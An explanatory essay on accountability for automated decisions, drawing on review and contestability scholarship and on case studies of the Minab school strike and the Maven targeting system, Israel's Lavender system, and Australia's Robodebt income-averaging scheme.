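# Internal review and accountability to the people affected by automated decisions

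## Internal review, accountability and what affected people can see

In internal review, people or systems inside an organisation, or answerable to it, check the organisation's decisions. Armed forces, welfare agencies and online platforms rely on it when they use automated systems. Software proposes a target, a debt or a post to take down, and staff confirm the proposal or audit it afterwards. Layered approval requires a decision to pass several such checks in sequence. Officials, executives and the laboratories that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) often cite these layers when asked whether they are accountable.

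A decision can pass every layer of internal review, though, without the person it harms ever learning that anyone made it. Suppose a city pays a woman a monthly housing benefit. A program that compares benefit files with payroll records flags her because another woman with the same name and date of birth has started a job. A caseworker confirms the flag, and a team leader approves the whole batch. An audit unit later samples the batch and finds that staff followed procedure. The payment stops, and the woman finds out when her rent fails to go through. Everyone in the office did their work, but she had no chance to tell them that the new job wasn't hers, which would have settled the matter. She is an affected person, meaning someone who bears the effects of a decision, whether or not they use the system or have any relationship with its operator.

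### Accountable to whom

Whether the city is accountable for that decision depends on what "accountable" means, and people use the word loosely. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, likened the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, who may be one official or a whole agency, has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

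Scholars disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens kept them because without the possibility of a sanction, the actor is only handing over information. But he chose the softer word "consequences" over "sanctions" so as not to exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. An agency that publishes its statistics is transparent, but it is not being held to account unless a particular forum examines them. Consultation before a policy begins is also excluded, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct.

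Internal review is a harder case. A superior can be a forum, so if the team leader can demand the caseworker's reasons, reject them and put a note in the caseworker's file, every element of the definition is present. Bovens describes large organisations as chains in which each middle manager is a forum for the staff below and an actor towards the managers above. Approval in advance fits the definition less well. A manager who only sets limits exercises what Bovens calls control, and nobody has to justify anything. A manager who demands reasons and can refuse to sign is closer to a forum, because Bovens counts the power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences.

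So officials who cite their approval layers may well be describing real accountability. But Bovens's first question about any arrangement is to whom the actor must answer, and inside an approval chain that is a manager, not the person affected. In a public body, the chain continues from the top official to a minister, then to parliament and then to the voters. The woman with the stopped benefit can therefore judge the government's conduct as a whole at elections every few years, but an affected person with no vote in that country cannot do even that. Agencies sometimes account directly to clients and citizens, but Bovens found that they mostly did so voluntarily, and that the people listening often had no power to judge or sanction them.

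Adding layers of approval can make things worse for an outsider. Bovens describes what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that nobody outside can work out who did what. Each additional approver can sincerely say that somebody else decided. Courts often get round this by holding the organisation liable as a single body, so an affected person does not have to identify who was responsible, though she still needs a way to bring her case to court.

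### Contesting, explaining and keeping records

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examined what organisations and individuals think it involves, using public submissions on the eight ethical principles for AI that the Australian government proposed in 2019. Contestability was one of the eight, and 65 of the 116 published submissions touched on it. Respondents disagreed about whether it was a value in itself or a means to fairness and accountability, but they agreed more about the steps it requires. A person has to learn that there is a decision and that she can challenge it. She then needs enough explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, and a clear route to a review that ends in a new decision. Most respondents had in mind the channels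 that already exist for human decisions: reconsideration by the same body, or external review by a tribunal, ombudsman or court. Most respondents were companies and academics, so the study is a better guide to how institutions understand contestability than to what affected people want from it.

Explanation is only one step in that process. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her for "insufficient credit history". She now understands the refusal, but she still cannot check whether the lender had the right data or find out whether a correction would change the result. Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, claimants with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and claimants with none succeeded in 1 of 11.

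Those figures should not be treated as decisive. One researcher did all the coding. In borderline cases Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about the system, which comes close to counting strong cases as cases with access. People with no evidence also seldom sue. Stewart accepts that selection almost certainly explains much of the gap, and uses the data to identify where challenges fail. Access to evidence was not enough in six cases against online platforms, where the claimants had full access but all lost because American law shields platforms from liability for what users post.

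Explaining a model's output is also not enough because an account of how the model weighed its inputs would expose only some of the ways a decision can go wrong. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists several. Developers may have trained the system on biased data or programmed the rules of the benefit incorrectly. The agency may hold false information about the person. An official may misread an unclear recommendation. A probabilistic tool will also produce some errors even when everybody does everything right. Landau and colleagues therefore want claimants to be able to raise facts that the program never considered. If the legal standard is "medical necessity", for example, claimants should be able to prove it using factors that are not in the software.

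*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes that organisations make their automated processes "reviewable" by keeping well-chosen records at every stage, from the decision to buy or build a system, through the training and testing of the model, to its use and any later audit. The idea comes from English administrative law, where judges mostly consider whether an authority reached a decision lawfully, rather than whether the outcome was right. A reviewer can do much of this without understanding how a model works internally. It may be enough to know which factors the designers chose, what data staff entered and what the official did with the result. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording and releasing everything, because that threatens privacy and can make the relevant facts harder to find.

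The records they have in mind are "not necessarily for those subject to decisions". Regulators, courts and the organisation's own managers may be the main readers. The city in the example could keep flawless logs without the woman being any better informed. She still depends on the logs indirectly, because if she challenges the decision and the city cannot reproduce it by getting the same output from the same inputs, the reviewer has little to examine.

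In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose a legal right to contest automated decisions in the United States, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. American proposals at the time focused on assessing whole systems in advance, and Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right as well. They sort possible designs along two axes, one from precise rules to open-ended standards, and the other from mainly prescribing a procedure to also giving the person substantive rights, which provide legal grounds on which she can win.

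The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions. However, Lyons and colleagues note that official guidance suggests an internal review by the organisation that made the decision will satisfy this right.

The main objection to relying on individual challenges is that they put the work on the person with the least time, money and information. She also cannot detect some faults from her own case, such as discrimination against people like her. Lyons and colleagues call contestation a last line of defence, and cite research by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, which found governments using the existence of an appeals process as a reason to resist reform. These are good arguments for audits and independent oversight, but an auditor who looks at averages may never come across the woman whose payment stopped because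 of someone else's job.

### Fair procedure and the right to decide

People care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as about what they get. Psychologists and legal scholars use the term procedural justice for the fairness of the process, as distinct from whether the outcome is favourable. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews three decades of this research and opens with a policy that backfired. In the 1980s New Jersey sent smaller car-accident claims to compulsory but non-binding arbitration hearings, hoping to reduce the number of trials. Few of these claims had been going to trial anyway. Private settlements fell from 92% of cases to 45%, and the courts ended up with more hearings. The most common reason litigants gave was that they wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning.

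The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divides judgements of procedural fairness into two parts, how a decision is made and how people are treated. People judge the decision-making by whether they have a voice and whether the decision-maker is neutral. They judge their treatment by whether the authority shows respect and whether they trust its motives. Treatment may well matter more. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy*, an article in the Albany Law Review, reports that public views of the courts depended most on whether judges seemed trustworthy and concerned about ordinary people, and less on whether they allowed people a voice or decided impartially. Researchers have also linked fair procedure to people's willingness to comply.

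All of this concerns perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide. Justified legitimacy is its actual right to do so, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* traces the descriptive concept to the sociologist Max Weber, who explained the stability of a political order by people's faith in it, and contrasts it with the normative concept, which sets a standard that power has to meet. An authority can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A scrupulous office may serve people who have good historical reasons to distrust it. The opposite case, in which people accept an authority that lacks the right to decide, is more worrying. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites research in China in which legal formalities, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, led respondents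 to see government policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate.

MacCoun concludes that people can be manipulated because they value fair procedure. If a courteous hearing makes people more willing to accept a decision, an organisation can offer one and leave the decision unchanged. People feeling better about a review process is therefore weak evidence that the process works for them.

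### Four tests

Together, these sources suggest checking whether an affected person gets four things: notice that a decision was made, reasons for it, a hearing by someone independent of the decider, and a remedy if it was wrong. None of these is new. The US Supreme Court held in 1950 that notice must be reasonably calculated to tell interested parties what is happening and let them object, and Landau and colleagues treat notice as the condition for everything else. Stewart's list of ways challenges fail starts with a person who knows of the decision but has no reasons for it, so it leaves out cases where people never learn that an automated decision was made about them.

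In the housing case, the city gives notice if it writes to the woman when it stops the payment and tells her that a computer match played a part. A letter that cites "a change in circumstances" would technically contain a reason, but she could do nothing with it. If the city names the employer and the start date, she can reply the same afternoon that she has never worked there. The test of reasons ought to require details she can check and dispute.

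She needs a hearing from someone other than the caseworker or team leader, and that person needs access to the file and freedom to look beyond the payroll match. Abiri would accept an appeals unit inside the organisation if it is structurally separate and backed by an outside body, which seems reasonable. A remedy means restoring the missed payments and correcting the record, because otherwise the same match will stop her benefit again next month.

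A remedy for her is separate from consequences for the city. The city might quietly repay everyone who complains but leave the matching program as it is and hold nobody in the office responsible. It might also dismiss the head of the department and repay no one. The four tests also do not settle whether an organisation should hold a given power in the first place. Abiri makes this point about online platforms, where good procedure can legitimise how a company moderates speech without showing why that company should moderate it.

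### What internal review is for

Organisations have sound reasons to check their own decisions, and outside review cannot replace all of this work. Staff can catch a mistake before it affects anyone, while people can appeal only after a decision has been made. Several respondents in the study by Lyons and colleagues thought internal review was also the practical choice after a decision, because the body that runs a system is usually best placed to reverse its decisions. Courts are slow and expensive. A central team can also get hundreds of caseworkers to apply the rules the same way, while separate appeals may treat similar cases differently. Bovens warns that too much scrutiny can turn agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies".

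Secrecy is the most contested of these reasons. Internal reviewers can look at fraud indicators, intelligence or other people's personal data that an organisation could not safely give to a claimant. That justifies withholding some material, but hardly ever the decision itself. The city can keep its matching formula confidential and still tell the woman which job it thinks she has. Stewart suggests also letting claimants submit altered inputs to see whether the result changes, which would tell them more without disclosing the model.

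Internal reviewers lack the affected person's knowledge. They work from the file, and if the file is wrong, more reviewers may only confirm the error. A benefit office can later correct such an error by apologising and paying the arrears. But when a decision kills someone, only checks made beforehand could have helped that person, and any later notice, reasons or hearing can reach only the survivors.

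## Military targeting: the Minab school strike and the Lavender system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths in war, names 157 people who died there, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. Eleven days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible.

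Teachers heard that morning that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Many parents later said the first missile came half an hour or less after the call. Nobody in Minab could have challenged the choice of target in that time, even if they had known about it, so the children's safety depended on the checks the US military makes before it fires.

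### From the database to the strike

The military treats a fixed site such as a base as a "deliberate" target, which staff select and study in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe the usual sequence. Analysts add the site to a list that US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, has compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and other reviewers check the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. If anyone in this chain had identified the Minab building as a school, the military would have taken it off the list.

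The error began in the database. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had sent Central Command an entry for the school building with a code marking it as military, and that officers there used this information to draw up the coordinates. Satellite images show that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, long before the strike, and that the site later had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

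In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a software tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people who chose them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. Other accounts mention only "changes", so it isn't clear how explicit the warning was.

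The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on staff entering information by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, six years before the strike, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system. The tools were still disconnected when the war began.

Somebody should have checked such an old entry against recent pictures, because intelligence officers are supposed to confirm ageing target data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and interprets satellite photographs. The Decoder reports that the imagery in this case was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, and its age alone can't explain the mistake. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises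 a Bloomberg investigation which found that a 2018 image already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Either somebody looked at a picture of a school without recognising it, or nobody looked closely. Albergotti's sources suggest this could happen because a reviewer who sees the word "base" and has no older picture for comparison has little reason to doubt the label.

American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted the Minab target. Reviewers can also ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel when something looks odd, but military experts could not tell Albergotti whether anyone had done so.

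Other warnings reportedly did reach the right people. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report by Cohen from July, cites sources who said that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If that is right, people with authority overrode a safeguard that worked, which is more serious than the design fault that left a note lost in an unconnected tool.

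The candidate targets also went into the Maven Smart System, a program from the American company Palantir that combines satellite imagery, radar, intelligence reports and other data, and lets staff plan strikes on one screen. It can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend weapons. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the reporter Katrina Manson, says that Maven has more than 179 data feeds and that language models raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Minab site was entered with its old military label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The published accounts don't describe a malfunction, and the recommendation followed from that label.

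Commanders had the final say over what to strike. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers worked in parallel and much of the preparation came earlier, so this average does not show how long they spent on each target. But Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for further confirmation. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, made the same complaint to O'Connor (2026) for the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, and added that mistakes were the predictable result.

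EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision at Minab. That is very likely true, but it settles little about accountability, because none of these accounts names the officer who approved the target or describes what information that officer had.

### When every check reads the same record

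A simple calculation helps to explain how so many layers could miss one school. The figures are illustrative and don't come from the Minab case. Suppose that three checks each catch 80% of errors, and that they are independent, meaning that an error which slips past one check is no more likely than any other to slip past the next. Each check misses 20%, so together they miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

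Out of 1,000 errors, 8 get through. When an organisation describes its layers of approval to a parliament or a newspaper, it usually encourages its audience to make this calculation.

Now suppose that 30% of the errors sit in a record that all three checks rely on and none verifies. Those 300 errors all get through, because every reviewer compares the decision with the same false entry and finds that they match. The checks still work on the other 700 errors and miss 0.8% of them, which is between 5 and 6. The total share that gets through is

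0.3 + (0.7 × 0.008) = 0.3056, or about 30.6%.

A fourth check of the same kind would reduce the share only to 30.1%. If the organisation instead checked the record itself against an outside source, and that check caught 80% of the false entries, the share would fall to about 6.6%.

Real checks are neither fully independent nor fully dependent, and the 30% figure is made up. Still, an outside source would have exposed the error about the Minab building. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He also said that AI which copies current practice can speed up that kind of error.

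The calculation is also the best argument for putting more software into targeting. A program could search the web for every entry on a list of thousands, which no analyst could do. Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, with mismatches referred to a person. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. How much such checks help depends on whether they use sources other than the military's own records.

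### Human error or reliance on AI

Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the mistake, but in March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the reason. They thought it was a kind of human error common in wartime. A week later, Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, said they believed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs had missed the school. They thought AI would probably not have made the same mistake, since it can take in far more information.

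In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review gave Bloomberg a different account, listing overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, alongside bad intelligence and outdated imagery. They said some Central Command staff had trusted the system too much, and some had expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

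Much of the conflict between the March and September sources disappears if the origin of the error is separated from the failure to catch it. The false label came from a database that people maintained badly, as the March sources said, and nothing reported since contradicts them. The September sources add a reason nobody corrected it. Officers who think the software has already checked for stale records are less inclined to check themselves. Their failure to check is a human error and also an effect of introducing the software.

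On this second question, the September account deserves more weight. Its sources knew the internal review, which had been running for months, while the officials who spoke in March stressed that their findings were preliminary. But the September sources are anonymous, and nobody outside has read the review. The contractor also has a clear interest in blaming the data, and officials may have an interest in blaming the contractor's product.

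Accounts of Claude's role also vary. The Decoder reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and Defense One (2026) likewise treats it as one component of a larger system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. None of these accounts connects Claude with the entry for the Minab building.

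Several agencies shared responsibility for Maven. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept the target records. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplied imagery and ran Maven's image-analysis work, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. Central Command built the strike list. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that all oversight of Maven move to the Chief Digital and AI Office. This is a clear case of Bovens's problem of many hands, since a bereaved parent in Minab would need to understand this whole division of responsibility to know whom to blame.

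### The investigation and the unpublished report

According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. On 5 March, Reuters reported an initial internal finding that the United States was likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

After a strike, the military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two within a week and established that the US had hit the school. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence to determine what happened. As of early July, nobody had ordered that review, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

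A US official told Cohen that the first stages had shown the need for a thorough investigation by someone outside Central Command and the agencies involved, and that this investigation was meant to replace the third stage. This is a reasonable argument, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the faulty data and would have been reviewing its own work. One of Cohen's sources replied that both could have gone ahead at once. Cohen's report also gives another reason to doubt the official explanation. In 2025 the agency's third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claims of success. The White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. Cohen's sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat.

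Central Command appointed an investigating officer from outside its own chain of command, which gave the inquiry some independence. But Central Command had commissioned the inquiry itself, and it withheld the findings after receiving them in April. It also let only a handful of officers see the interviews with service members, so commanders who were still ordering strikes in Iran could not easily learn from them. The US official said the findings were delayed because the failures went back years, involved several layers and needed further examination.

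That may explain why a final report takes a long time, but not why the government could not say whose missiles they were. When an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

Congress has tried to get the report and failed. On 12 March, 121 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Pentagon replied that Central Command had begun an investigation and would share the results once it was complete. On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for the findings within a week. On 8 October, House members wrote again to ask for a date by which the public would see an unclassified version (Rep. Crow's office, 2026). A week later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November.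 A policy analyst quoted in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the administration did not "want to remind voters" of the killings. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the findings were still unreleased.

The Pentagon has said throughout that the incident is under investigation. Hegseth said in the summer that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, which does not answer a charge that it failed to check. Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces was possible, but also said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". According to Airwars, the US had by June said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base.

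The House letter describes another strike on 28 February, which killed 21 civilians at a sports hall in Lamerd. Independent analysts attributed it to an American missile, and the Pentagon denied responsibility. On 1 September an explosion at a wedding in Kuhestak killed five people, including a four-year-old boy. The Washington Post reported that US Navy aircraft had fired six weapons at a nearby communications complex and that one had missed. Nobody can say whether an earlier report on Minab would have prevented either incident. The Lamerd strike happened on the same day as Minab, and a weapon missing its target is a different kind of failure from a wrong label. But Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk with AI in targeting is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", and so far hardly anyone can use the results of the Pentagon's checks.

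### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The US military's programme for civilian harm mitigation and response placed staff in the regional commands. Their job was to identify schools and other places where civilians were, and to investigate and learn from strikes that killed civilians. In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support these staff.

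By the time of the strike, little of this remained. Torpey, following Bloomberg, reports that staffing across the department had fallen by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The House letter gives almost the same figures for Central Command and says that the Center of Excellence shrank from more than 30 staff to seven. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

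The cuts also affected no-strike lists, the military's records of schools, hospitals, places of worship and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Center, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date and were updating it until Hegseth cut the office.

The evidence doesn't quite show that the cuts caused the deaths, though one former Pentagon official told the Associated Press roughly that they did. The wrong label predated the programme and remained uncorrected while the programme was at full strength. A team of ten could not have examined 1,000 targets in depth in the days before a war. But the cuts removed a group that started by asking where civilians were and used sources other than the target database. In the calculation above, this was the check most likely to be independent of the others.

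### What outsiders could establish

The US government has given the families in Minab little that would pass any of the four tests. It has not formally told them that it fired the missiles. The reasons they can read come from newspapers quoting anonymous officials. The published accounts mention no hearing or payment.

Iran's government has made things harder for the families. It shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out. The Associated Press found that families feared retribution for speaking, and it heard reports of people being detained for contact with foreign media. A resident said all the parents had to attend a state funeral. Iran's negotiators called their team "Minab 168", after the official death toll, but four months after the strike there was no public list of the dead.

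Airwars compiled a record of the people killed in the Minab school strike. Its researchers used social media posts, local news and interviews with relatives, and built family trees to link siblings and parents. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156 and published details of the victims. Airwars still required an independent source for each name. It first confirmed at least 152 deaths and later raised that minimum to 157. Other counts still circulate, including 175 in the House letter. The record publicly acknowledges each person who died, which neither the American nor the Iranian government had done for the families. Airwars can't explain how the building got onto the target list, because that information is in American files.

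In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. News reports differ over which war crime. Torpey describes it as launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes the phrase "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The passages in Torpey's report concern recklessness. The mission concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and had struck while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian.

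The charge of recklessness depends heavily on what commanders knew. If they bypassed warnings about stale data, as CNN's sources say, the mission's conclusion looks strong. If the warnings were vague or routine, the failure might be closer to negligence. The unpublished report could probably settle which it was. The mission can publish a judgement but cannot make the US hand over its files or respond, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's findings.

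### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The quality of the human approval at Minab is unknown, but people who approved targets in Israel's war in Gaza have described how they did it. *Lavender*, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, is based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data about known militants and searched the rest of the population for people who resembled them. In the early weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

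The officers said the army let them rely on these lists about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and handled dozens a day. He mainly confirmed that the person was a man, since the armed wings have no women. He thought he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

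If the 90% accuracy rate held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them were wrong. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. The officers said some people were wrongly listed because they had the same name and nickname as a militant, or used a phone that had once belonged to one. These are ordinary record-matching errors, like the one in the housing benefit example, and checking that the target was male would catch them only if the wrong person was a woman. Twenty seconds was too short, but more time would not have helped much unless the officer also had to look at the evidence behind the score.

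Many of the people at risk were relatives or neighbours of the militants and did not have high scores themselves, so even a perfectly accurate list would not have protected them. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a single junior militant, and that it often struck such men at home, after another program signalled that they had arrived.

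In a statement to the Guardian, which published the officers' accounts at the same time, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

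The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Both sides agree that software combines intelligence on suspected militants and that a person is involved before a strike. The military describes what its directives require of that person, while the officers describe what they did under pressure in the autumn of 2023. These descriptions can both be accurate, since a rule can require independent examination without setting how long it must last.

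A talk at Tel Aviv University in early 2023 makes it difficult to believe the military's flat denial that any system predicts who is a militant. In the talk, which the Guardian later reported, the head of data science and AI in Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning during fighting in Gaza in 2021 to find unknown militants from the characteristics of known ones. The speaker also said that people, rather than the software, made the decisions. The talk doesn't prove anything about Lavender or about 20-second approvals. The only evidence on the length of the checks is still the accounts of a few anonymous officers and the military's written rules, which conflict. Logs of who opened which file, and for how long, could settle this, but the military has not published any.

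### Complaints after a strike

A family in Gaza that wants to challenge a strike can complain to Israel's Military Advocate General, the army's chief legal officer. For combat incidents, that office often first asks a General Staff team of officers from outside the chain of command involved to gather the facts. The Advocate General then decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The same office advises commanders on which attacks are lawful, so it may have to judge conduct that its own lawyers approved.

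Few complaints have had publicly visible results. In 2025, Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity, reviewed 52 cases since October 2023 in which the Israeli military had said it was investigating or would investigate alleged harm or wrongdoing by its forces. In 46 of them (88%), the military had either closed the case without finding fault or reported no outcome. One case had ended in a prison sentence, for the abuse of detainees. The charity drew its cases from English-language media, so they are the ones under the most outside pressure, and some of the open cases may still produce results. The military says it examines exceptional incidents in accordance with Israeli and international law.

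A civil claim is no easier, because a 2012 Israeli law prevents residents of territory the government has designated as enemy territory from suing the state for damage caused by its forces. The government designated Gaza as such in 2014, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2022. Relatives of someone Lavender had wrongly marked would also have to know that the person had been given a score, and nobody notifies them.

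American law also restricts compensation. The Foreign Claims Act lets people abroad seek compensation for damage by US forces, but excludes damage caused by combat. The military can make condolence payments, but they are voluntary. Compensation may also affect how civilians later behave towards troops.

Few people have got further through the US military's review process than Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a Syrian. On 26 October 2019, American aircraft fired on a van carrying him near the village of Barisha, during the raid in which the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died. The attack maimed him and killed the two friends with him. He said they were civilians. The American broadcaster NPR found him, published his account and sued the Pentagon for its records. The US military reviewed the strike and rejected his claim. It later carried out a second review, which it never released.

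## Robodebt: tribunal rulings that did not stop an automated debt scheme

Unlike the families in Minab and Gaza, Australians who received automated welfare debts in the years after 2015 could appeal for free to an independent tribunal that had the power to set the debt aside. Hundreds of people appealed and won. The government corrected their debts but kept sending the same kind of demand to other people.

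The scheme had several official names, but the public called it Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

### A year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

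Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings to Centrelink every two weeks. Employers separately report each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the year. Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two records was only a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers picked the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

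Under Robodebt the department dropped most of that work. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the Commission's overview, describes a plan to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible. The department asked each person to explain the discrepancy. If the person did not reply, could not prove their figures or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the employment period the employer had given, which was often the entire financial year.

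A simplified example shows how this could create a debt out of nothing. Australia's tax year runs from July to June. A student draws a benefit from July to December, finishes her course, and from January earns A$1,500 a fortnight without claiming anything. Suppose that people on her benefit can earn A$150 a fortnight before it goes down, and then lose 50 cents for each further dollar. She earned nothing while on the benefit, reported nothing and owes nothing. Her employer reports A$19,500 for the year and gives no start date. The software spreads this over 26 fortnights:

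19,500 ÷ 26 = A$750 a fortnight.

It therefore treats her as having earned A$750 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was studying, and calculates that Centrelink overpaid her each time by

(750 − 150) × 0.5 = A$300.

Over 13 fortnights the supposed debt comes to A$3,900, and the department could add a 10% penalty of A$390.

Both records in this example are accurate. If the department asks the student through the website whether she earned A$19,500 that year, she will probably say yes, because she did. The Commission found that the department did not warn people that it would use this answer to average their pay. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed out on the Austaxpolicy website that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

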